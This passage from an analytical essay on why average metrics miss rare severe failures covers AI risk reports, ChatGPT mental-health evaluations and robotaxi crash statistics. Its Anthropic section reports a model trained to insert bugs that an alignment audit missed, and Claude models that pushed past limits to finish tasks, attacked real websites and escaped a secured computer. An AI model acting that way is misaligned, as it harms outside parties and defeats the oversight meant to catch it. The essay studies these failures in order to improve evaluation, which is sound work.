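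Anthropic also published evidence against its own methods. In one exercise, its researchers trained a model to insert bugs into code only after it had been used in several sessions that shared a memory file. The alignment audit missed this model, although monitoring detected its harmful behaviour. Audits had caught the misaligned models in all earlier exercises of this kind. Anthropic concluded that its audit can miss behaviour that occurs rarely, or never, in the situations it covers.

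METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence about Opus 4.6 "generally clearly represented", with room for more analysis in places. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, was more critical. That section concerned Anthropic's models as of July 2026, so the review did not cover the April documents on Mythos Preview.

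METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic and METR disagree mostly about what keeps the risk low. In April, Anthropic assumed that Mythos Preview might be able to carry out every harmful plan it considered if the model were unmonitored and could try repeatedly. The one limit Anthropic relied on was the model's poor ability to act covertly. METR gives much more weight to limits on the model's capabilities. If METR is right, the risk could rise with the next large gain in capability even if behavioural tests show no deterioration. Anthropic similarly wrote in April that a much more capable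 model with the same tendencies would probably pose a higher risk, and that safeguards therefore have to improve faster than before.

The record since April supports Anthropic and METR on different points. The incidents Anthropic has published fit its description of the known failures as overzealous attempts to finish an assigned task. But its tests missed the most serious behaviour of early Mythos Preview, and a misconfigured exercise revealed more in July. Both facts support METR's doubts that the same methods would find a different and more dangerous kind of failure.

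### What incident reports can and cannot show

The descriptions of incidents were more useful than the rates for predicting what would go wrong next. In April, July and October, models continued a task past a limit that should have stopped them. A reader could not tell from a destructive-action rate of 0.3% that the next incidents would involve real companies and government websites. The descriptions also showed how severe the failures were, and Anthropic revised its own assessment in response to incidents, without citing a rise in any measured rate. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

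Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in April in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. They argued that managing the risk has to depend mainly on live monitoring and incident handling rather than on tests before release.

Descriptions of incidents are much weaker evidence about frequency. A company chooses which incidents to publish, and it finds more when it looks harder. Anthropic had improved its monitoring since Opus 4.6, which may account for some of the additional incidents with Mythos Preview. People also leave out details when they retell an incident. For example, the escape from the secured computer sounds spontaneous if they omit that a simulated user had asked for it.

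A denominator helps only if it counts real opportunities for the failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the number of cybersecurity cases and the number of transcripts scanned, which works out to about one case in 120 million transcripts. But the failure required both an instruction to attack a system and an accidental connection to the internet, and most of those transcripts presumably had neither. The failure rate may have been high when both were present, since Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Someone planning the next exercise would need to know how many runs had both conditions and in what share of them the model attacked.

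## ChatGPT and mental health: what a 65 to 80 percent reduction measures

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. OpenAI did not publish the share of responses that fell short before the update, so readers can't work out what share still do.

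### Three measurements of one update

OpenAI covered three topics: emotional reliance on the chatbot, self-harm and suicide, and severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania. The 65% to 80% reduction is its estimate of the change in real conversations, which it calls production traffic. OpenAI also scored the models automatically on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations per topic, and clinicians rated about 1,800 responses.

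| Topic | Poor responses in production traffic | Compliance in difficult tests | Failures in difficult tests | Undesired responses, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% fewer | 27% → 92% | 73% → 8% (89% fewer) | 39% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% fewer | 77% → 91% | 23% → 9% (61% fewer) | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% fewer | 50% → 97% | 50% → 3% (94% fewer) | 42% fewer |

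Compliance in the tests on psychosis and mania rose by 65 percentage points, and the match with the 65 percent reduction is a coincidence. The production figure for self-harm and suicide also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the new model, so the model may not account for the whole reduction.

The clinicians found smaller improvements, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older baseline than the August version of GPT-5 that OpenAI used elsewhere. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) had already reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further 65% reduction would bring the total reduction to about 74%, far above the clinicians' 39%. These figures come from different sets of conversations, so they need not agree.

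Disagreement among the clinicians could also explain part of the gap, since they agreed on only 71% to 77% of verdicts. Suppose a new model cuts undesired responses from 40% to 10%, a 75% reduction, and each clinician misjudges 15% of responses at random. Two clinicians would then agree about 75% of the time, and their ratings would show a fall from 43% to 22%, a reduction of only 49%. But some of the clinicians' actual disagreement probably reflects uncertainty about how best to answer a person in crisis, which more careful rating would not remove.

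### Checking the test scores

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the scores to one decimal place. With the decimals dropped, those for psychosis and mania (27.3% to 92.6%) and for emotional reliance (50.7% to 97.6%) match the announcement. The addendum does not include the announcement's 77% and 91% for self-harm. It instead reports separate tests on self-harm intent, where compliance rose from 87.4% to 93.3%, and self-harm instructions, where it rose from 80.5% to 89.0%. Any average of 87.4% and 80.5% would be above 77%, so OpenAI must have used other conversations or criteria for the announcement.

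Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave new scores for the same August and October models.

| Test | Failures, as published in October | Failures, as published in November |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 72.7% → 7.4% (90% fewer) | 74.9% → 5.6% (93% fewer) |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% → 2.4% (95% fewer) | 31.2% → 1.4% (96% fewer) |
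| Self-harm, intent | 12.6% → 6.7% (47% fewer) | 10.7% → 10.7% (no change) |
| Self-harm, instructions | 19.5% → 11.0% (44% fewer) | 14.2% → 5.7% (60% fewer) |

The large improvements on psychosis, mania and emotional reliance remained, but the one on self-harm intent disappeared. OpenAI explains in later system cards that scores for older models can vary between publications, so a single self-harm score deserves little weight.

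### Difficult tests and ordinary traffic

OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. A failure rate of 73% therefore does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of conversations about psychosis in August 2025. Many of the test conversations are very long and already contain undesired replies from earlier models. On easier conversations, almost every model would score close to 100%, and the test could no longer measure progress.

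This selection makes the tests good for measuring progress on known problems. They are less suited to finding new problems because they contain few conversations that the old model handled well and the new model might handle badly.

Measurements of live traffic include such conversations, but poor responses are so rare there that the estimates are noisy. These measurements can also disagree with the difficult tests. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, had a failure rate of 11.7% in the difficult tests on psychosis and mania, about double the October model's 5.6%, but OpenAI saw a slight improvement in a trial with real users, with low statistical confidence. On emotional reliance, both kinds of measurement suggested that the new model was worse.

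### The missing starting rate

OpenAI roughly estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the other two groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

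These are estimates of how many people may be in distress, and they do not show how many received a poor response. For one topic, the remaining number of poor responses per week is

$$M \times q \times r \times (1-R)$$

where $M$ is the number of messages a week, $q$ the share of messages that show signs of the problem, $r$ the share of replies to them that fell short before the update, and $R$ the relative reduction. For suicidal thoughts or intent, OpenAI gives $q$ as 0.05% and $R$ as 65%. The announcement does not give $M$, but the more important omission is $r$. If 2% of replies fell short before the update, 0.7% still do. If 40% did, 14% still do. Both are consistent with the announcement, and the test failure rate of 23% can't stand in for $r$ because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty.

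Estimating $q$ and $r$ also depends on finding the relevant conversations. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about one message in 10,000. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 99% of sensitive messages and 99% of ordinary ones. In a million messages, it would find 99 of the 100 sensitive ones but also flag about 10,000 ordinary ones. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to screening for a rare disease. The relative reduction is less vulnerable to detection errors, because it stays correct if the company misses the same share of poor responses before and after an update. However, it would be too high if the new model's failures were harder to detect.

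OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) contains the closest published figures to the missing rate. OpenAI took broadly representative conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically.

| Topic | Estimated violations per million outputs, GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 54 | 27 |
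| Self-harm | 36 | 27 |
| Emotional reliance | 162 | 96 |

These estimates give a starting rate as well as a reduction, but they measure failures as a share of all outputs, including answers about homework and recipes. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, a model that answered all of those badly and everything else well would answer 99.95% of messages well. Readers cannot recover $r$ by dividing these rates by the message shares from October, because the model, the period and the definition of a failure all differ. The rates also don't account for safeguards outside the model.

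At such low rates, differences can also be due to chance. If each self-harm figure came from a million outputs, the difference between 36 and 27 violations would not be statistically significant. OpenAI calls the method experimental in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and warns that the estimates sometimes have significant biases.

### What a score per response leaves out

Like the destructive-action rate for Claude Mythos Preview, a compliance rate does not measure severity. A 65% reduction could come entirely from fixing replies that were slightly too agreeable, while replies that encouraged self-harm remained. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *GPT 5.5*, made a related point about OpenAI's later mental health tests, which only check whether the model violated a policy.

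Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) stress in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer from the non-profit Partnership on AI, that suicide risk is not binary and that a person can move towards crisis and back within one conversation. They add that ending a conversation with someone in crisis may itself do harm. An evaluator who scores each reply separately could approve a refusal that leaves the person without support.

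In a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT, his parents allege in part that OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely on isolated prompts, according to the complaint as quoted by Tech Policy Press. PPC Land reports that the complaint gives success rates of 100% on single prompts about self-harm and 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The longer conversations were probably harder in other ways too, so length may not explain the whole gap.

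Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused the death and argues that it directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had also classified 377 messages as self-harm content. If an evaluation scores each response separately, every appropriate referral raises the result, whatever the other replies contained. An evaluator assessing the whole history would have to judge the replies together, along with what the system did as the warning signs accumulated.

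### Long conversations and the May 2026 update

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that broke the rules. For the October update, OpenAI tested long conversations chosen because failure was highly likely, and reported that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". It did not state whether this was a percentage of replies or of whole conversations.

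OpenAI later introduced tests in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies, so each conversation can develop differently. The score is still the share of messages that comply with policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the default model of May 2026 scored 91.3% on self-harm, compared with 92.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 97.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI considers the new model largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant and saw no increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users.

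The 91.3% compliance rate doesn't show how many conversations contained a violation. If every conversation had ten replies, the 8.7% of replies that broke policy could all be in 8.7% of the conversations, or they could be spread over 87% of them, one per conversation. OpenAI could settle this by also publishing the share of conversations with at least one violation.

On 14 May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described a more direct response to risk that builds up over time. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to consider warning signs from earlier in a conversation when it interprets a later request. When the signs are spread over separate conversations, a specialised model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

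| Difficult test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% better | 16% better |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% better | 52% better |

OpenAI describes these figures as improvements in "safe-response performance" and gives no starting scores. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose by half (for example, from 60% to 90%), that they rose by 50 percentage points (from 40% to 90%), or that failures fell by half (from 40% to 20%). On the first reading, at most 67% of responses in those tests were safe before the update, so at least a third were unsafe.

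The safety summaries received average scores of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. These averages can obscure serious errors, as can the averaged audit ratings in the study by Chen and colleagues. If the scale starts at 1, up to about one summary in six could have had the lowest score for accuracy. OpenAI also tested ordinary chats and found that users did not meaningfully prefer responses with or without the summaries, which suggests that the extra caution has little downside for most users.

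The tests have since come to better reflect how risk accumulates over a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests that use conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI reports significant gains over earlier models on all of these tests.

### How much the reduction is worth

OpenAI has a good case that the October update helped. The model improved on all three topics in production traffic, difficult tests and clinicians' ratings. The clinicians' ratings matter most, because OpenAI used its own written guides to train the model and to track its performance. A high compliance score therefore partly reflects how well the model learned the company's definition of a good response. A large relative reduction is also useful whatever the starting rate. If the remaining failures are no more severe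 on average than before and usage stays the same, 65% fewer failures means 65% less harm from them.

Critics have questioned whether the desired behaviour is the right target. Casey Newton of Platformer examined a sample response that OpenAI had published to show how ChatGPT should discourage emotional reliance. The response ended by asking what made talking to ChatGPT feel easier than talking to people. Newton objected that this invited the user to keep talking and to compliment the chatbot. Saltz and Leibowicz find that AI companies have not yet agreed on what counts as an appropriate response in a crisis or how to measure safety over time.

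City AM's *ChatGPT* questioned what the improved compliance scores show about preventing harm. It quoted Sahra O'Doherty, president of the Australian Association of Psychologists, who warned that AI "reflects back what you put in", which becomes dangerous when a person is already at risk. She was warning about chatbots in general and did not dispute OpenAI's arithmetic.

Measuring prevented harm directly would be very hard. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. A study would therefore need to follow many people to detect whether a chatbot's replies affect deaths. Ratings of responses are a reasonable substitute for now, but a model can improve on them without any measured change in what happens to its users.

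## Robotaxis: fewer crashes overall and rare severe events

Robotaxi companies can measure harm more directly than OpenAI, because crashes leave records and human drivers provide a baseline. Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, have both reported that their cars crash far less often than human drivers. Cruise published its figures five days before the worst accident in its history. Waymo has much stronger evidence, but California still barred its driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

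### Cruise's first million miles

On 27 September 2023, Cruise (2023) compared its driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. It estimated that its cars had 65% fewer collisions overall, 94% fewer in which they were the primary contributor, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* covers 5.6 million miles of human driving recorded between 2016 and 2018, excluding some faster roads. Cruise assumed that the ride-hail drivers were the primary contributor in half of the crashes, rather than determining this for each one. That share roughly matched a subset of the data.

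The sample of Cruise's own driving was much smaller, since the percentages came from its first million driverless miles. Those percentages imply the following numbers of crashes.

| Type of collision | Human drivers, per million miles | Cruise, implied number | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.9 | about 23 | 65% | 47% to 78% |
| Primary contributor | 32.45 | about 2 | 94% | 78% to 99% |
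| Meaningful risk of injury | 11.76 | about 3 | 74% | 25% to 95% |

The intervals leave out uncertainty in the human rates, so the real uncertainty is larger. Cruise still had reasonable evidence that its cars crashed less often. But the largest percentage reduction was based on about two crashes, and the reduction in crashes that could injure someone might have been as small as a quarter.

### The accident of 2 October

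On 2 October, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her too, then moved forward and dragged her about 20 feet before its final stop.

*ODI Resume* (2025), a summary by the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the software fault. After some collisions, the software would try to pull the car over, out of traffic, and it could do so even when the car should have stayed still. A pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car could trigger this error.

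California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October and accused the company of concealing the second movement. Cruise (2024) later released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. Cruise tried to play the officials the full video but did not point out the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting reports that their car, rather than the Nissan, had caused the accident.

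On 7 November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The company said that a car with the new version would have stayed still on 2 October. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operating.

### Why a collision count missed the fault

A collision adds one to the count whether the car then stays still or drags someone. If the accident had happened during Cruise's first million miles, the overall reduction in crashes would have fallen from 65% to about 63%, and the reduction in crashes with a meaningful risk of injury from 74% to about 66%. The 94% reduction in crashes where the Cruise car was the primary contributor would not have changed if Cruise had named the Nissan as the primary contributor.

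Grading crashes by severity would not have isolated the fault either, because Cruise's benchmark already placed any collision with a pedestrian or cyclist among the most severe, whatever the car did next.

The fault was also unlikely to show itself in ordinary driving. NHTSA examined 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians, and only five involved a collision. The dragging required both a rare situation and a wrong response to it:

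$$\Pr(\text{dragging per mile}) = \Pr(\text{hitting a person low on the ground, per mile}) \times \Pr(\text{pulling over} \mid \text{such a collision})$$

The first factor can be tiny even when the second is close to 1. Counting miles measures only their product, so a million uneventful miles provide almost no evidence of how the car would respond. A simulation, or a test with a dummy on the ground, measures the second factor directly. If the software usually responded as it did on 2 October, a few runs would have been enough to find the fault.

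### Errors shared by a whole fleet

Cruise recalled all 950 vehicles because they ran the affected software. A human driver may also make a terrible decision after a crash, but other drivers would not necessarily make the same one.

Suppose 1,000 cars each meet a new kind of hazard. If each driver independently has a 1% chance of mishandling it, about ten will do so, and the number will almost never exceed 20. Now suppose all the cars run the same software, which has a 1% chance of always mishandling the hazard and a 99% chance of never doing so. The expected number of errors is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. The standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 100.

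Real fleets fall between these extremes because two cars rarely meet exactly the same situation. Their failures can still be strongly correlated, as Waymo's were in freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect. In five events in Phoenix on 19 April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

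Shared software also makes a fault easier to correct. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation, whereas nobody could retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly. But if the correction is inadequate, the whole fleet still has the fault.

Waymo may have had this problem with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, states that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

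### Waymo's results by severity

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's latest figures, which cover more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo also publishes the results by severity, in classes that overlap, so a crash that seriously injures someone also counts as an injury crash.

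| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Estimated crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |

Grouping crashes by severity keeps the many minor ones from hiding a change in the rare serious ones. Each injury class also includes all crashes with more severe outcomes. Waymo explains that a serious-injury class that excluded deaths could make a technology look safe if its crashes tended to kill people instead of injuring them.

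The serious-injury figures imply that Waymo had about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Cruise's 74% reduction was also based on about three crashes, but only 12 were expected. The 95% interval for Waymo's reduction is therefore much narrower than Cruise's, at roughly 85% to 99%.

Part of the 82% reduction comes from Waymo's assumption that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 48% figure includes crashes in which a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo car.

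The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same places. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, of which Waymo's driverless cars had 64. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

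Waymo's rate of all reportable crashes was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. IIHS notes that the Austin sample was relatively small, so the increase there may be noise. The same kind of noise makes the lowest of several group scores unreliable. In Waymo's more recent data, its cars had 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin than human drivers.

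IIHS also identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles, but could not calculate a crash rate. Companies have to report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, which only Waymo provides voluntarily. Outside researchers therefore could not use the federal data to check Cruise's percentages.

### Mileage needed to compare fatal crashes

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference. The mileage needed depends on the human crash rate per mile, $r$, and the true reduction, $R$. Over $M$ miles, human drivers would have $rM$ crashes on average, and the robotaxis would have $(1-R)\,rM$. If crashes occur independently, the standard deviation of each count is the square root of its average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction at the usual 95% confidence level, an evaluator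 needs approximately

$$M = \frac{\big(1.96 + 0.84\sqrt{1-R}\big)^2}{r\,R^2}$$

The first three rows below use the human rates Waymo published. The last row assumes one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a round number close to the US average. At that rate, about one in 21 crashes in Waymo's most severe class would be fatal.

| Outcome | Miles to detect 20% fewer | Miles to detect 50% fewer | Miles to detect 80% fewer |
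|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 49 million | 7 million | 2.3 million |
| Airbag deployed | 114 million | 16 million | 5.3 million |
| Serious injury or worse | 880 million | 124 million | 41 million |
| Fatal crash (assumed rate) | 18 billion | 2.6 billion | 850 million |

Doubling the assumed fatal-crash rate would halve the mileage in the last row. An actual comparison would need a local rate for the same kinds of road and consistent units, because one crash can kill several people and involve several vehicles. Waymo's comparisons count vehicles involved in crashes, not crashes or injured people.

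At the assumed rate, human drivers would average about 2.7 fatal crashes over 271 million miles, with a 7% chance of having none. So even if Waymo's cars had been involved in no fatal crashes over that distance, the record would fall short of the usual standard of evidence.

According to Quartz (2026), Waymo's total through March was over 220 million miles, so the company added roughly 50 million in the quarter ending that month. At that pace, it would need about three more years to reach 850 million miles and nearly 12 to reach 2.6 billion. A growing fleet would reach those totals sooner, but the software would change many times before then. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher quoted by Sataua, cites these constant changes as a reason for caution about the existing figures. Waymo could analyse each version separately, but it would have far fewer miles for each.

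Simulation can provide evidence sooner. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are encouraging for the kinds of situations in which human drivers have fatal crashes. But reconstructing human crashes is unlikely to reveal errors that human drivers rarely make, such as seven cars entering the same closed lanes in one day.

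### The freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California's freeways, calling those operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Several Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

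Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

| Recall | What happened | Collision | Remedy by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes | Eight events from 1 October to 6 November, and three more on 9 November | None | Freeway driving suspended, permanent fix still in development |
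| Manual traffic control | A car followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly obstructed the officer | One | Software update completed on 6 November |

The first recall concerned much the same problem that Waymo had tried to correct in June. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo had also updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Only days later, three cars entered lanes marked off with cones.

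The 82% reduction could not have revealed this problem. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few miles on freeways. Including freeways would still not have shown these events, since none of them caused a crash. To detect them, an evaluator would have to count how often the cars entered closed lanes and divide by the number of closures they encountered, not by total miles.

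### Weighing prevented crashes against avoidable failures

Waymo's defenders can cite the company's estimate that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes, 55 of which would have been serious or fatal. These are net figures for surface streets, so they already account for the injury crashes that Waymo's software caused there. A hidden fault would have to cause another 55 serious or fatal crashes over a similar distance to cancel the benefit in that category.

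The remaining crashes are also not mainly software failures. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* examined the 45 most serious crashes over several months. The crash that was arguably most clearly Waymo's fault resulted from a mechanical failure. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that found that deploying a system only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for a much safer one.

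Waymo's reduction of about 95% in serious crashes compared with human drivers is a strong argument against withdrawing robotaxis until they are perfect, but it is not a reason to leave a known fault uncorrected. The relevant comparison for that decision is with the same fleet without the fault, not with the average human driver. If a software change could prevent one of Waymo's three serious crashes, the reduction would rise only to about 97%, but the change would prevent a third of the serious crashes that still happen. Reimer thinks that human performance is a reasonable starting point, but that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" as they expand.

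California's restriction is consistent with both arguments. Waymo can continue to drive on surface streets, where the evidence of a benefit is strong and it provides more than half a million rides a week. The pause on freeways could lead to more crashes if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often there, but Waymo has not published a comparison for freeways, so nobody can yet estimate the effect. To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards; a further drop in its average crash rate would not be enough.

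## Which ways of reporting would have shown each failure

The headline figure in each earlier case was the wrong one for finding the failure, as with Waymo's crash rate. The table compares eight ways of reporting across ten failures, because the jailbreak and robotaxi cases each contained two.

Each way of reporting is assumed to come with the data it needs. Counts by severity class require someone to grade the failures. A tail forecast, which predicts the worst query from a small test, requires repeated sampling. The worst-split and CVaR columns use the figure the evaluators reported: accuracy for the images, the change in logits for steering, and the share of the gap closed for automated research. "Partly" means the figure would show only some of the failure or would depend on a further choice by the evaluator.

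| Failure | Mean relative gain | Median or interquartile mean | Geometric mean | Worst split | CVaR | Harm rate with size of loss | Counts by severity class | Tail forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier loses accuracy under mild corruption | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Steering moves about a third of inputs the wrong way | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
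| More accurate X-ray models tend to do worse on an unlisted group of images | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Training method improves one benchmark and worsens another | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Requests draw a harmful answer once in thousands of tries | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hostile website defeats a coding agent that passed 720 runs | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
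| Claude Mythos Preview takes rare, damaging actions | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT still gives an unknown number of dangerous replies | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian after a collision | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Waymo cars enter closed lanes without crashing | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |

### What each figure can detect

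All ten failures are known cases in which an average hid something, so the first column does not measure how often averages mislead. The differences between the other columns are more informative. Harm rates, severity counts and tail forecasts would together have shown six of the ten failures, and no other figure would have fully shown any of the remaining four. A harm rate counts the inputs on which a new system does worse than the old one, but it counts a deleted database the same as a failed search. Severity counts distinguish the two, and a tail forecast estimates the risk of failures too rare to appear in the test.

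The median and the interquartile mean showed the failures hardly better than the mean did. The interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommended, discards the worst quarter of results. TENT harmed 6 of 75 image conditions, or 8%, so an interquartile mean of the changes would have dropped all six. In the steering example, where 60% of inputs gain 3 units and 40% lose 2, the interquartile mean is +1.5, higher than the mean of +1. The median helps a little with the training method from the automated research. The median was 2.0% of the gap closed, which shows that the method did little on a typical benchmark, but not that it made one benchmark worse.

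The geometric mean shows that regression only because Chen and colleagues added a veto that sets the score to zero. But a veto can be too strict. Their ten winning methods all lost some accuracy on IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, so all would have scored zero if IFEval had counted.

The worst-split result does not show the image classifier's losses because they occurred in the conditions where accuracy was highest. Ranking the conditions by change in accuracy, instead of by accuracy itself, would have shown them. CVaR also shows the losses only when it is calculated from the changes. The mean score of the worst six conditions rose, but the mean of the six worst changes was negative.

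For the four failures without a "Yes", the evaluators lacked data that no formula could supply. The X-ray evaluators lacked the right attributes for defining a group. Comparing two models image by image would have revealed new errors but not what the affected patients had in common. The tests of Claude Code and Cruise's first million miles did not include the situation that led to each failure. Severity counts would have included Waymo's closed lanes only if the company had also graded events without a collision.

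By contrast, the ordinary mean clearly showed the collapse of image classifiers in long streams once Press and colleagues ran a long enough test.

### Ranking inputs by how much they changed

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, apply a tail measure to changes. They placed 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of meaningless pseudo-words before benchmark questions and measured how often eight language models still answered correctly. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the probability of a correct answer to question $i$, with the $N$ changes sorted so that $\Delta_{(1)}$ is the largest fall. *Worst-tail degradation* is the average fall among the worst-affected $K$ per cent:

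$$\mathcal{W}_K = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\Delta_{(\ell)}, \qquad m = \Big\lceil \frac{K}{100}N \Big\rceil$$

This is CVaR applied to changes, with the sign reversed so that a larger value is worse. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang used the worst 10%.

| Model and benchmark | Mean change in accuracy (points) | Average fall in the worst tenth (points) |
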